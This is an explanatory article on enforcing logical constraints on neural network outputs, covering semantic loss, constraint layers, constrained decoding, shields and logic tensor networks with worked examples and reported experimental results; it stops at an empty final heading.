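# Enforcing logical constraints on neural network outputs

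## Logical constraints on a network's outputs, and where they can act

A logical constraint on a neural network is a rule, written in a formal language, that specifies which outputs are allowed. Such rules matter when some combinations of outputs would be nonsensical or harmful. For example, a traffic light cannot be red and green at once, and a program that recommends medicines should never pair two that are dangerous together. Training adjusts a network's numerical parameters until its outputs match a set of examples well, but this does not guarantee that the outputs will obey a rule, even if every example does. Most work on this problem is part of neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with logic and other explicit symbols.

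In *ROAD-R*, Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues (2022) used 22 driving videos in which people had drawn boxes around road users and traffic lights and tagged each box with some of 41 labels. They wrote 243 constraints that every tagged box satisfied. Six leading video models of the time broke at least one of these constraints in more than 90 percent of their predictions. One model detected road events better than another but also broke more constraints.

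### From probabilities to a prediction

The last layer of a typical classifier produces numbers between 0 and 1, which serve as probabilities, and a further step turns them into a definite prediction. This step can apply a threshold, for example reporting "pedestrian" if the number for pedestrian exceeds 0.5. Where an output can take several values, such as a colour or a digit, the system usually picks the most probable one. It can also choose a value at random in proportion to the probabilities, as language models often do when they pick the next word.

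Whether a network's output satisfies a rule can depend on how its probabilities are turned into predictions. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dashcam image for which a network assigns a probability of 0.9 to a red light and 0.2 to a pedestrian. Suppose it also assigns 0.4 to "stop". With a threshold of 0.5, the network predicts a red light but no stop, which breaks the rule that a car must stop for red lights and pedestrians. With a threshold of 0.3, it predicts both a red light and a stop, which satisfies the rule. If the system instead draws each of the three values at random and independently, it breaks the rule about 55 percent of the time, because the chance of drawing a red light, a pedestrian or both is 0.92 and the chance of not stopping is 0.6.

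A guarantee is a proved statement that a property holds for every output under stated assumptions, so it must specify how the output is chosen from the network's numbers. *CASPER* (Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2026) describes a final layer whose guarantee applies to choosing the maximum. In its example, a shape must always be yellow, but the network gives yellow 0.3 and another colour 0.5. The layer changes these to 0.405 and 0.395. Choosing the maximum now satisfies the rule, but sampling from the adjusted numbers would still give a forbidden colour about 60 percent of the time. *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (Ahmed, Teso and colleagues, 2022) describes a layer that gives every forbidden output a probability of exactly zero, so its guarantee also covers samples.

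### The driving rule

A Boolean variable is a symbol that is either true (1) or false (0). A formula joins variables with words like "not", "and", "or" and "if … then". An assignment gives each variable a value. It satisfies the formula if those values make the formula true, and violates it otherwise. A network's output satisfies a constraint in the same sense.

Marconato and colleagues use the rule that a self-driving car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. In symbols, this is (P ∨ R) → S, where ∨ means "or" and → means "if … then". The three variables allow eight assignments.

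| Pedestrian (P) | Red light (R) | Stop (S) | The rule is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | satisfied |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | satisfied |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | **violated** |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | satisfied |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | **violated** |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | satisfied |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | **violated** |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | satisfied |

The three violations are the cases in which the car has a reason to stop and does not. The second row, in which the car stops on an empty road, is allowed because an "if … then" formula is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. In one of their examples, Marconato and colleagues use a stricter, two-way version, "stop if and only if there is a pedestrian or a red light", which also forbids the second row.

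"Pedestrian" and "red light" are concepts, which are symbols whose values the network itself predicts from the camera image. The formula relates these symbols to one another but does not check them against the actual scene. If the network fails to detect a child on the crossing and drives on, its output is the first row of the table, which satisfies the rule.

Realistic constraint sets allow too many label combinations to list in a table. The 41 labels of the driving videos have about 2.2 trillion possible combinations, and Giunchiglia and colleagues counted 4,985,868 that satisfy all 243 constraints, or roughly one in 440,000. They also left out some rules that seem sensible, such as "Pedestrians should cross at crossings". Real pedestrians cross elsewhere, and a system that could only output combinations obeying the rule would be unable to report it when they do.

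### What other formal languages add

The driving rule belongs to propositional logic, in which each variable stands for a whole statement and the list of variables is fixed in advance. First-order logic adds objects, properties of objects, and the phrases "for all" and "there exists", so one sentence can cover any number of objects. *Deep Learning with Logical Constraints* (Giunchiglia, Stoian and Lukasiewicz, 2022), a survey that sorts methods by the richness of their logic, gives the example "for all x, if x is a shark then x is a fish". *The DeepLog Neurosymbolic Machine* (Derkinderen, Manhaeve and colleagues, 2025) observes that nearly all neurosymbolic models define the meaning of their logic through propositional formulas. For the shark sentence, this means a separate copy for each object.

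A grammar describes which strings of symbols are well formed, whatever their length. It can require every opening bracket to have a matching closing bracket at any depth of nesting, which no formula over a fixed list of variables can do. A temporal rule concerns the order of events, such as "after stopping at a red light, stay until it turns green". It applies to a whole run of behaviour and may be a safety property (something bad never happens) or a liveness property (something good eventually happens).

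### Soft and hard constraints

A soft constraint is one that training rewards but the finished system can still violate. A hard constraint is one that the system is built to satisfy on every output it returns. The terms describe how a rule is applied, not how important it is, so even a rule that lives depend on is a soft constraint if it is applied only through training.

Derkinderen and colleagues illustrate the difference with the rule that an alarm should sound if there is a burglary or an earthquake, which has the same form as the driving rule. One design trains a network to predict all three separately and penalises it when the predictions clash, so the constraint is soft. The other design predicts only burglary and earthquake and computes the alarm from them, so the predictions cannot clash.

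Hard constraints are not obviously better than soft ones. *Imposing Hard Constraints on Deep Networks* (Márquez-Neila, Salzmann and Fua, 2017) introduced a workable way to train networks under hard constraints, but it did no better than the existing soft methods. That result is old, and later methods have overtaken it on several tasks. A more lasting reason for caution is that the rule itself may be wrong, and a wrong hard constraint can make a correct answer impossible to give. Lazzari, Presutti and Vergari (2026), in *To Neuro-Symbolic Classification and Beyond by Compiling Description Logic Ontologies to Probabilistic Circuits*, cite tolerance of imprecise knowledge as an advantage of soft constraints.

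Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors*, tested this by having language models turn written descriptions into formulas, then enforcing the formulas as hard constraints. In one task, a small model's formula admitted only 2 percent of the valid outputs. The system's F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, fell by 0.11, compared with 0.04 or 0.05 with correct machine-written formulas. Formulas that admitted too many outputs did less damage. In a path-finding task, formulas that admitted 1.75 times as many outputs as they should have lowered F1 by at most 0.03, probably because the network had learned from its training data to avoid most of the bad outputs they let through. The network may stop avoiding those outputs when the data change.

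### Four places where a constraint can act

**The training loss.** Training adjusts the network to reduce the loss, which normally measures how far the outputs are from the right answers. A designer can add a term that grows as the outputs become more likely to violate the formula. The best-known such term is the semantic loss, introduced in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2018). It is the negative logarithm of the probability that an output sampled from the network satisfies the formula. Computing this probability takes weighted model counting, which adds up the probabilities of all satisfying assignments. The formula plays no part after training, so the constraint is soft.

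**The output layer.** A constraint layer is a final layer that makes the constraint hard, meaning that its output satisfies the constraint for every input. For the driving rule, a layer like the one Ahmed and colleagues built would set the probabilities of the three forbidden rows to zero and scale up those of the other five so that they sum to 1. The formula remains in use whenever the system runs. The difficulty is the amount of computation, since each added variable doubles the number of rows.

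**Each step of text generation.** A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so a layer cannot check the whole text in advance. Constrained decoding instead acts before each token is chosen, blocking every token that would make a valid finished output impossible. For example, if a car's controller accepts only the commands "stop" and "go", a model that has written "st" can only continue with "op".

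**The action sent to the environment.** In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and reward, and its outputs are actions that affect its environment. *A survey of neurosymbolic artificial intelligence* (Mättas, Järv and Tammet) describes shields as filters that block disallowed actions while the system runs. A shield often has to anticipate violations. A fast-moving car five metres from a red light can no longer stop in time, so the shield must intervene earlier. This requires a model of how the car and the road behave, and the shield's guarantee depends on the accuracy of that model.

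An experiment by Konathala and colleagues separates the effect of enforcing constraints during training from the effect of enforcing them in use. The task is to find the lowest-weight path across a 12-by-12 map from the computer game Warcraft II. A plain network produced a valid path for 62.5 percent of the maps. When the CASPER layer was present in training and then removed, the figure was 60.5 percent. When the layer was added only after training, every path was valid, and the share of optimal paths rose from 59.7 to 78.3 percent. Training with the layer as well raised that share only to 78.7 percent. Removing the layer may have left so little benefit because a network can rely on the layer's corrections during training instead of learning the rule itself. The result does not apply to penalties in the loss, where the network has to satisfy the constraint unaided and often gets much better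 at it.

### Three measurements

Researchers in this field report three numbers that are easy to confuse: how often the output satisfies the constraint, how often each part of the output is right, and how often the whole output is right. Xu and colleagues call these "constraint", "incoherent" and "coherent" accuracy, while Ahmed and colleagues call them "consistent", "Hamming" and "exact". The figures below come from Ahmed and colleagues' tests on finding the shortest path in a small grid, where the output marks each edge as on or off the path.

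| Network (percent of test cases) | Constraint satisfied | Single outputs right | Whole output right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 7.0 | 85.9 | 5.6 |
| Semantic loss | 75.2 | 83.1 | 28.5 |
| Semantic probabilistic layer | 100.0 | 88.5 | 37.6 |

In the first row, the semantic loss slightly lowered accuracy on single edges but multiplied the number of fully correct paths by five. These results are consistent because a path is fully correct only if all 24 edges of the 4-by-4 grid are right. A network that got each edge right with probability 0.859, independently of the others, would get all 24 right less than 3 percent of the time. (In their own earlier run of this test, Xu and colleagues had measured 69.9 percent satisfaction with the semantic loss.) On the Warcraft maps, too, the plain network got more single outputs right than the semantic probabilistic layer (97.7 percent to 96.3)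 but far fewer whole paths (55.0 percent to 78.2), so comparing only single outputs would lead to choosing the wrong system.

The opposite mistake is to assume that an output is correct because it satisfies the constraint. On larger Warcraft maps, 30 by 30, the CASPER layer produced a valid path every time but the minimum-cost path 12.1 percent of the time. That shortfall may be tolerable for this task, since a higher-cost path still reaches the destination. It may not be tolerable for the driving rule, because a car can satisfy that rule on every output by never moving, or by failing to detect pedestrians and driving into them.

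*Position* (2026), a paper on certified correctness, sets out conditions under which symbolic methods should take priority over learning alone: hard constraints exist and people can specify them, checking an answer takes much less computation than finding one, and violations have serious consequences. Driving clearly meets the last condition but only partly meets the first, because nobody has a formula for driving well, only for parts of it such as when to stop. This leaves open whether enforcing a rule secures the good behaviour that people wrote it for or only the property they wrote down.

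## Semantic loss: the probability that an output satisfies a formula

Xu and colleagues defined the semantic loss for a network that outputs one probability for each variable in the formula. Sampling an output then means drawing each variable separately, making it true with the probability the network gives it. For a formula α and outputs p₁ to pₙ, the negative logarithm of the chance of satisfying the formula is

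L(α, p) = −log Σₓ q₁ · q₂ · … · qₙ

where the sum runs over the assignments x that satisfy α. Each qᵢ equals pᵢ if x makes variable i true, and 1 − pᵢ if x makes it false.

Suppose a driving network assigns probability 0.3 to a pedestrian (P), 0.2 to a red light (R) and 0.4 to "stop" (S). Five of the eight possible truth assignments satisfy the rule (P ∨ R) → S.

| P | R | S | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
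| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.336 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.224 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.056 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.096 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.024 |

The probabilities of the assignments that satisfy the formula add up to 0.736, so the semantic loss is the negative natural logarithm of 0.736, or about 0.31. Raising the probability of "stop" to 0.9 would cut the loss to about 0.05. Lowering the pedestrian probability would also cut the loss, even if there were a pedestrian in the road.

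During training, the designer adds the semantic loss to the ordinary loss and chooses its weight. The semantic loss doesn't depend on the correct label, so it also works on unlabelled examples. Xu and colleagues tested it on images of handwritten digits, with a formula requiring the output to be exactly one of the ten digits. With only 100 labelled images, adding the semantic loss raised accuracy from 78.5 to 98.4 percent. When every image was labelled, it made almost no difference, because the network already satisfied the formula on nearly all of them. Much of the gain came from making the network's predictions more confident, since an older penalty on uncertainty, which uses no logic, reached 96.3 percent.

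### The axioms

Many loss functions shrink as a network's outputs get closer to satisfying a rule. Xu and colleagues listed properties that such a loss should have, then proved that the semantic loss is the only function, up to a constant factor, that has all of them.

One of these axioms, monotonicity, requires that a stricter formula never has a lower loss. The two-way rule "stop if and only if there is a pedestrian or a red light" is stricter than the one-way rule. For the outputs above, its loss is 0.67, while the one-way rule's loss is 0.31.

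Monotonicity also explains why logically equivalent formulas get the same loss. Two formulas are equivalent if the same assignments satisfy both. Each is then at least as strict as the other, so neither can have the lower loss. The driving rule is equivalent to "if there is a pedestrian, stop, and if there is a red light, stop", so a designer can write it either way without changing the loss. Losses based on fuzzy logic, in which statements can be partly true, generally lack this guarantee that equivalent formulas get the same loss.

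The designer has to treat the two halves as one formula. Their separate losses, 0.198 and 0.128, add up to 0.326, but the correct loss is 0.307. Under a further axiom, losses add only when the formulas share no variables, and both halves here contain "stop".

The other main axioms relate the loss to probability. A formula that is always true has zero loss. A formula consisting of a single variable has loss −log p, as in ordinary training on a label. If two formulas cannot both be true, their satisfaction probabilities add.

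### Weighted model counting and circuits

The sum above is a weighted model count, where a "model" is an assignment that satisfies the formula. Realistic formulas have too many assignments to list, so Xu and colleagues compile the formula once, before training, into a circuit, which is a graph of additions and multiplications that computes the same sum.

Take the rule that exactly one of three variables is true. The usual way to write it is "at least one is true, and no two are both true":

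(X₁ ∨ X₂ ∨ X₃) ∧ (¬X₁ ∨ ¬X₂) ∧ (¬X₁ ∨ ¬X₃) ∧ (¬X₂ ∨ ¬X₃)

where ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". Simply replacing "or" with addition does not work here. For the outputs (0.7, 0.2, 0.4), the first bracket would come to 1.3, which is not a probability. Compilation rewrites the formula as

(X₁ ∧ ¬X₂ ∧ ¬X₃) ∨ (¬X₁ ∧ X₂ ∧ ¬X₃) ∨ (¬X₁ ∧ ¬X₂ ∧ X₃)

In this form, "or" can become addition because the alternatives it joins exclude one another, so the sum counts no assignment twice (a property called determinism). "And" can become multiplication because the parts it joins share no variables (decomposability). The circuit gives a probability of 0.336 + 0.036 + 0.096 = 0.468, so the loss is about 0.76.

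Circuits save work by reusing intermediate results. For "exactly one of n", a circuit can go through the variables in order, tracking only the probability that none has been true so far and the probability that exactly one has. The work grows in proportion to n, whereas the written-out sum takes about n² steps. A second pass, in the opposite direction, calculates how a small change in each output would affect the loss, which training requires. Both passes take time proportional to the size of the circuit, though for some formulas the circuit is very large.

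### A low loss does not mean a satisfied rule

The loss measures what would happen if the system drew its outputs at random, but most classifiers apply a threshold instead. Compare two outputs under the "exactly one" rule:

| Output | Satisfaction probability | Loss | After a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.7, 0.2, 0.4) | 0.468 | 0.76 | (1, 0, 0), satisfies the rule |
| (0.6, 0.55, 0.1) | 0.459 | 0.78 | (1, 1, 0), violates the rule |

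The losses are nearly equal, yet only the second output breaks the rule.

The mismatch can be far larger with more variables. Suppose a rule forbids 24 variables from all being true, and a network gives each of them a probability of 0.51. A random draw from these probabilities would violate the rule about once in ten million times, so the loss is almost zero. But the thresholded output sets all 24 variables to true, which violates the rule.

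A low semantic loss in training does not guarantee that outputs will satisfy the formula on new inputs. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) notes this limitation of soft penalties in general.

### Paths and sushi

Xu and colleagues tested the loss on two tasks with much harder formulas and deliberately used simple networks. The first was the shortest-path task on the 4-by-4 grid. For each of 1,600 examples, they removed a third of the edges at random and chose a start and a destination. The formula required a path from start to destination that visited no point twice, but the path did not have to be the shortest.

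The second task used data from 5,000 people who had ranked ten kinds of sushi. Given a person's ranking of six kinds, the network had to predict their ranking of the other four. It had 16 outputs, one for each pairing of a kind with a position, and the formula required them to form a complete ranking. Only 24 of the 65,536 possible assignments satisfy the formula. Both tasks used 60 percent of the examples for training and 20 percent for the final test.

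The table gives the 2018 results, followed by a 2022 rerun in which Ahmed and colleagues compared the loss with newer methods.

| Percent of test cases | Valid path | Right path | Valid ranking | Right ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018: plain network | 6.99 | 5.62 | 2.72 | 1.01 |
| 2018: semantic loss | 69.89 | 28.51 | 55.28 | 13.59 |
| 2022: semantic loss | 75.2 | 28.5 | 69.8 | 15.0 |
| 2022: semantic loss and entropy term | 91.6 | 30.1 | 96.0 | 18.2 |
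| 2022: semantic probabilistic layer | 100.0 | 37.6 | 100.0 | 20.8 |

The path formula defines what a path is, but the network still had to learn from labelled examples which path is shortest. Similarly, the sushi formula defines a valid ranking but contains no information about people's preferences. The network's valid rankings were correct about a quarter of the time, compared with 4 percent for random guesses among the 24 possible rankings.

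Training with the semantic loss made the network's remaining errors harder to spot, because most of them were valid paths. A program that checked each path against the formula would have caught over 98 percent of the plain network's errors, but only about 42 percent of the errors made with the semantic loss.

Later methods have improved on the 2018 figures, which are now mainly of historical interest. The first, *Neuro-Symbolic Entropy Regularization* (2022), adds a penalty on the network's uncertainty among valid outputs. *Semantic Loss Functions for Neuro-Symbolic Structured Prediction* (2024) explains that this helps because raising the probability that the constraint is satisfied steers a network away from invalid outputs but does little to help it distinguish between valid ones. The semantic probabilistic layer went further by enforcing the constraint as a hard constraint.

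The size of the benefit also depends on the task. Bortolotti and colleagues trained networks with the semantic loss, using correct formulas written by language models. On average, F1 changed by 0 to 0.02, depending on which language model wrote the formulas. The gains were concentrated in the most tightly constrained tasks, such as Sudoku, where F1 rose by 0.11 to 0.15. The researchers suggest that ordinary training on labels already makes invalid combinations unlikely in the other tasks.

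### The independence assumption

The semantic loss multiplies the probabilities of the individual outputs. This assumes that the outputs are independent given the input, meaning that once the input is known, knowing one output does not help predict another. Most neurosymbolic systems also make this assumption, which makes the computation much easier.

van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2024), in *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning*, argued that it also makes networks overconfident. Their example is a traffic light that cannot be red and green at once. A network unsure which lamp is lit should be able to give "only red" and "only green" a probability of one half each. With independent outputs, setting both lamps to 0.5 gives a 25 percent chance that both are on. The loss reaches zero only if the network is certain that red is off or certain that green is off, even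 when the image supports neither conclusion.

They proved that, for every formula, an independent network has zero loss only if the outputs it is certain about are enough by themselves to make the formula true. For the driving rule, it must be certain that the car stops, or certain that there is neither a pedestrian nor a red light. The same push towards certainty helped with the handwritten digits, where each image had one right answer.

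The independence assumption can also make training harder. If exactly one of two variables must be true, the loss is zero at (1, 0) and (0, 1) but positive everywhere between them. A network that has reached the wrong one must therefore pass through higher loss to get to the other.

One possible defence is to rule out the forbidden assignments and rescale the independent probabilities of the rest. With both lamps at 0.5, this gives one third each to "red", "green" and "neither", which expresses the uncertainty well. Van Krieken and colleagues answer that training on the semantic loss will not leave the lamps at 0.5. The loss is still 0.29 at that point, so training keeps pushing the network towards certainty.

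Faronius and Dos Martires (2025), in *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI*, blamed the training examples instead. They represented each lamp by a handwritten digit, 1 for on and 0 for off, and told the networks only whether each pair obeyed the rule. When the training data included pairs that broke the rule, networks with independent outputs learned to read the digits almost perfectly. Without those pairs, the networks classified every lamp as off. Faronius and Dos Martires concluded that their opponents had used a "truncated" semantic loss that left out negative examples.

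This reply is right about the experiment but does not cover the main use of the loss. The 2018 definition has no term for negative examples, and there are none to include when a rule holds for every correct output, as the driving rule should. Faronius and Dos Martires do note that in such cases the semantic loss normally accompanies an ordinary loss on labelled data, which can supply the missing evidence.

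In a rejoinder, *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025) used a task in which negative examples do not help. The network sees two digits, each 0 or 1, and learns only whether they differ. A network that reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 still answers correctly. All 20 networks with independent outputs learned to give the right answers, but 11 made this swap with high confidence. The data fit both readings equally well, so a well-calibrated network would give each a probability of one half. Networks with independent outputs cannot do this and still answer correctly.

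Their results also show that the independence assumption is only part of the problem. A network that used the first digit when predicting the second, and so did not assume independence, was just as overconfident when trained with the semantic loss. Its calibration error (the gap between its confidence and its accuracy) was 55 percent, the same as the independent network's. A different loss, which rewards spreading probability evenly over the valid readings, cut this to 10 percent, but on the traffic-light task it raised the same network's calibration error from 0.1 to 15 percent.

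Marra and colleagues treat independence as a modelling choice that some neurosymbolic systems make, so the proofs apply only to those systems. In *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* (2025), van Krieken and colleagues drop the assumption and report significantly better results on a set of benchmark tasks than models that assume independence.

### Extending the loss to text

Standard language-model training is a special case of the semantic loss, as *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) points out. The formula in that case specifies each token of the training text in order. Richer formulas can express relations between facts. In *Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024), fine-tuning with the semantic loss made a model's judgements of statements more accurate and more consistent. Ordinary fine-tuning on a set of basic facts was not enough,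 because about 90 percent of the statements were false and the model tended to call everything false.

Constraints on free text are harder to handle, because each token depends on all the earlier ones. Even computing the probability that the tenth word is "stop" requires summing over every possible sequence of nine words before it. In *A Pseudo-Semantic Loss for Autoregressive Models with Logical Constraints* (2023), Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck approximate the probability that a text satisfies the constraint. They draw one text from the model, then work out how probable each alternative token would be at each position if the rest of the text stayed the same. They treat these probabilities as independent and feed them into a circuit as before. The resulting loss penalises rule-breaking texts close to the one drawn.

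On Sudoku puzzles with ten empty cells, this raised the share solved from 22.4 to 28.2 percent. On the 12-by-12 Warcraft maps, the share of valid paths rose from 76.6 to 79.0 percent, and the share of lowest-cost paths rose from 62.0 to 66.0 percent.

They also trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to avoid a list of profanities and slurs, and scored its texts for toxicity automatically. The original model produced at least one toxic text in 25 attempts for 34.1 percent of prompts. Blocking the listed words during generation, which is a hard constraint, lowered this only to 27.9 percent, because text can be toxic without them. Fine-tuning the model on its own non-toxic texts lowered it to 14.1 percent, and adding the new loss, which is a soft constraint, lowered it further to 9.8 percent.

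## Logic tensor networks: formulas that are true to a degree

The semantic loss works on a fixed list of true-or-false variables. Many rules, such as "friends of smokers smoke", are instead about objects and the relations between them. For 1,000 people, that rule covers a million pairs, and compiling a formula of that size into a circuit can take far too long.

Logic tensor networks (LTN) avoid this step by using fuzzy logic, in which a statement can have any truth value from 0 to 1. Training makes a set of formulas as true as possible. Luciano Serafini and Artur d'Avila Garcez introduced the method in 2016, and *Logic Tensor Networks* (Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues, 2020) gave the full account that later work builds on.

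### Real Logic

LTN formulas are written in Real Logic, a language that looks like first-order logic but gives every symbol a numerical meaning. A constant names one object, such as a camera image, and stands for a vector (a list of numbers). The vector can hold known features, such as the brightness of each pixel, or learned numbers. A variable stands for a list of such vectors, such as those for all the images in a training batch. A predicate, such as Pedestrian(x), is a network that takes a vector and returns a truth value.

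Connectives become arithmetic. For truth values a and b, the product operators, which Badreddine and colleagues use throughout, are:

- not a = 1 − a
- a and b = ab
- a or b = a + b − ab
- if a then b = 1 − a + ab

When a and b are exactly 0 or 1, these give the same answers as ordinary logic.

"For all" and "there exists" become averages over the n objects that a variable stands for:

- for all: 1 − ((1/n) Σᵢ (1 − aᵢ)ᵖ)^(1/p)
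- there exists: ((1/n) Σᵢ aᵢᵖ)^(1/p)

The designer chooses p, which is at least 1. At p = 1, both formulas give the plain average of the truth values. As p grows, "for all" moves towards the lowest truth value and "there exists" towards the highest. For example, if a rule has truth values 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 for three objects, both formulas give about 0.63 at p = 1. With larger p, "for all" falls towards 0.1 and "there exists" rises towards 0.9.

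| | p = 1 | p = 2 | p = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| For all | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| There exists | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.84 |

The third object is an outright exception, so "for all" would be false in ordinary logic, but Real Logic averages that object's degree of truth with those of the other objects.

One more average combines the truth values of all the formulas into a single satisfaction score, and the loss is 1 minus that score. Labels are also formulas, such as "image 7 shows a pedestrian", so a better fit to the data can offset a violated rule in the average, and vice versa.

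### The same rule in different words

Suppose the driving rule's truth values are 0.3 for a pedestrian, 0.2 for a red light and 0.4 for "stop". If the rule is written as a single implication, (P ∨ R) → S, "pedestrian or red light" has a truth value of 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.44, and the whole implication has a truth value of 1 − 0.44 + 0.44 × 0.4 = 0.736. This equals the probability used in the semantic loss, because the product operators match the arithmetic of independent probabilities when each variable appears only once.

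The rule can also be written as "if there is a pedestrian, stop, and if there is a red light, stop". The two halves score 0.82 and 0.88, and their product is 0.7216. The meaning is the same, but "stop" now appears twice, and the calculation treats the two appearances as unrelated. If the designer instead enters the halves as separate formulas and averages them with p = 2, the score is 0.85. Joining the original rule to itself with "and" lowers its score to 0.54. Even "there is a pedestrian or there is not", which is always true, scores only 0.79.

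Other fuzzy logics have different weak points. Gödel logic takes the smaller value for "and" and the larger for "or", and its "if a then b" can be the larger of 1 − a and b. Łukasiewicz logic uses a + b − 1 for "and", a + b for "or", and 1 − a + b for "if a then b", cutting off each result at 0 and 1. The last column below shows how fast the single implication's score changes as each truth value rises.

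| Operators | One implication | Two joined by "and" | Rate of change for P, R, S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.736 | 0.7216 | −0.48, −0.42, +0.44 |
| Gödel | 0.7 | 0.7 | −1, 0, 0 |
| Łukasiewicz | 0.9 | 1.0 | −1, −1, +1 |

Gödel logic gives both wordings the same score. Łukasiewicz logic scores the second wording as completely true, even though the network's values for all three variables are far from both 0 and 1.

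### Gradients

The rates in the last column make up the gradient, which determines how training adjusts the network. With Gödel operators, training corrects only the pedestrian value, because the minimum and maximum each return just one of their inputs. With Łukasiewicz operators, the second wording has already reached 1, so its gradient is zero and it contributes nothing to training. The product operators adjust all three values, which is the main reason to prefer them. As with the semantic loss, training can also raise the score by lowering the pedestrian value, which with the product operators has slightly more effect than raising "stop" by the same amount.

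"For all" is computed as an average to avoid similar problems. The product of 1,000 truth values of 0.99 is about 0.00004, and its gradient is almost as small. With a minimum, each training step would correct only the worst object.

The product operators and averages still fail at truth values of 0 and 1. For example, if a and b are both 0, raising either one alone leaves "a and b" at 0, so neither gets a correction. Badreddine and colleagues fix this by moving truth values slightly away from 0 or 1 before applying the operators.

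For "there exists", a high p gives the largest corrections to whichever option already has the highest truth value. That option is random at the start of training, so Badreddine and colleagues begin with p = 1 and later raise it to 6.

### DL2

DL2, a method that Marc Fischer and colleagues introduced in 2019, uses penalties instead of truth values. The penalty for a condition such as "the stop output is at least 0.9" is zero if the condition holds and otherwise equals the shortfall. "And" adds penalties and "or" multiplies them, so the total is zero exactly when the formula is true. The two wordings of the driving rule get the same penalty because (a + b)c = ac + bc, but stating a rule twice still doubles its penalty.

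DL2 also handles "for all" differently from LTN, which averages over the objects in the data. DL2 searches near each training input for another input that breaks the rule, then trains on it. The search can miss the worst case, so it provides no guarantee about inputs that were not checked.

Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan, in *Towards Correct-by-Construction Machine-Learnt Models*, compared DL2 with four fuzzy logics on photographs of German traffic signs. The rule was that the total probability the network gives to a group of related signs, such as all speed limits, should be either very high or very low. To make the comparison fair, they searched for rule-breaking inputs with every logic and automatically balanced the rule against the ordinary loss.

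| Training (percent) | Correct predictions | Rule satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 56.7 | 22.2 |
| Gödel | 34.8 | 99.4 |
| Yager | 33.4 | 90.1 |
| DL2 | 31.9 | 84.1 |
| Reichenbach (product) | 28.0 | 79.8 |
| Łukasiewicz | 34.1 | 74.5 |

Gödel logic did best on both measures among the networks trained with the rule, despite its one-sided gradients. Flinkow and colleagues had expected better results from logics in which "and" becomes truer whenever either part does, a property Gödel logic lacks. They concluded that the best choice of logic depends heavily on the task. Training with the rule also lowered accuracy by at least about 22 percentage points under every logic, a large loss for a rule that was supposed to add background knowledge.

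### Smokers, friends and cancer

One of Badreddine and colleagues' experiments shows how LTN handles rules that conflict with the facts. It involves 14 imaginary people in two groups, one of eight and one of six. The system is given 12 friendships and the smokers in both groups, four in the first and two in the second. The cancer data cover only the first group, where two of the four smokers have cancer.

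The general rules are that nobody is their own friend, friendship is mutual, everyone has a friend, friends of smokers smoke, and smokers have cancer. Badreddine and colleagues also included "people without cancer do not smoke", which is logically equivalent to "smokers have cancer", so under the product operators that rule counts twice.

No assignment of true and false can satisfy all the rules and facts, because two smokers in the first group do not have cancer and five of the 12 friendships are between a smoker and a non-smoker. A strict logical system would find a contradiction, whereas LTN is trained to satisfy the rules and facts as far as possible.

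Each person was represented by five numbers, which were random at first. Training adjusted these numbers and three small networks, one each for "smokes", "has cancer" and "is a friend of". The rules that friendship is mutual and that nobody is their own friend had p = 6 because they were meant to have no exceptions. The other "for all" rules had p = 2, which tolerates some exceptions.

After 1,000 passes through the data, the system had learned the friendships as expected. It also inferred that the two smokers in the second group had cancer, which was not among the given facts. For the two healthy smokers in the first group, it shifted the given facts slightly towards the rule that smokers have cancer. It only partly satisfied the rule that friends of smokers smoke, because satisfying it fully would have contradicted too many facts. Badreddine and colleagues then evaluated two statements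 that were not among the rules. "Everyone with cancer smokes" came out close to true, and "anyone with cancer is friends with everybody" came out close to false.

These are sensible compromises, but the example has no held-out answers to check them against. It also shows how lightly the scores penalize violations. If the networks had reproduced every known fact exactly and predicted cancer for both smokers in the second group, two of the six smokers would have broken the rule "smokers have cancer". The rule would still have scored 0.62 at p = 2 and 0.86 at p = 1, partly because all eight non-smokers count as satisfying it perfectly.

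### First-order rules at scale

The advantage of fuzzy truth is that the value of a formula follows directly from the values of its parts, so a graphics processor can compute it in one pass of arithmetic for many objects at once. The designer writes a rule only once, however many objects the data contain.

Badreddine and colleagues tested logic tensor networks (LTN) on pairs of handwritten numbers labeled only with their sum. The formula required that some digits match the images and add up to the given total. With 1,500 training examples of two-digit numbers, LTN got 88.2 percent of sums right, while an ordinary network got 2.1 percent. DeepProbLog, a system that computes exact probabilities, had reached 87.2 percent. Each LTN step took less than three times as long as a step of the ordinary network. The accuracy figures for LTN and the ordinary network are averages over the best 10 of 15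 runs, because about one LTN run in five got stuck at the start.

### Extensions from 2026

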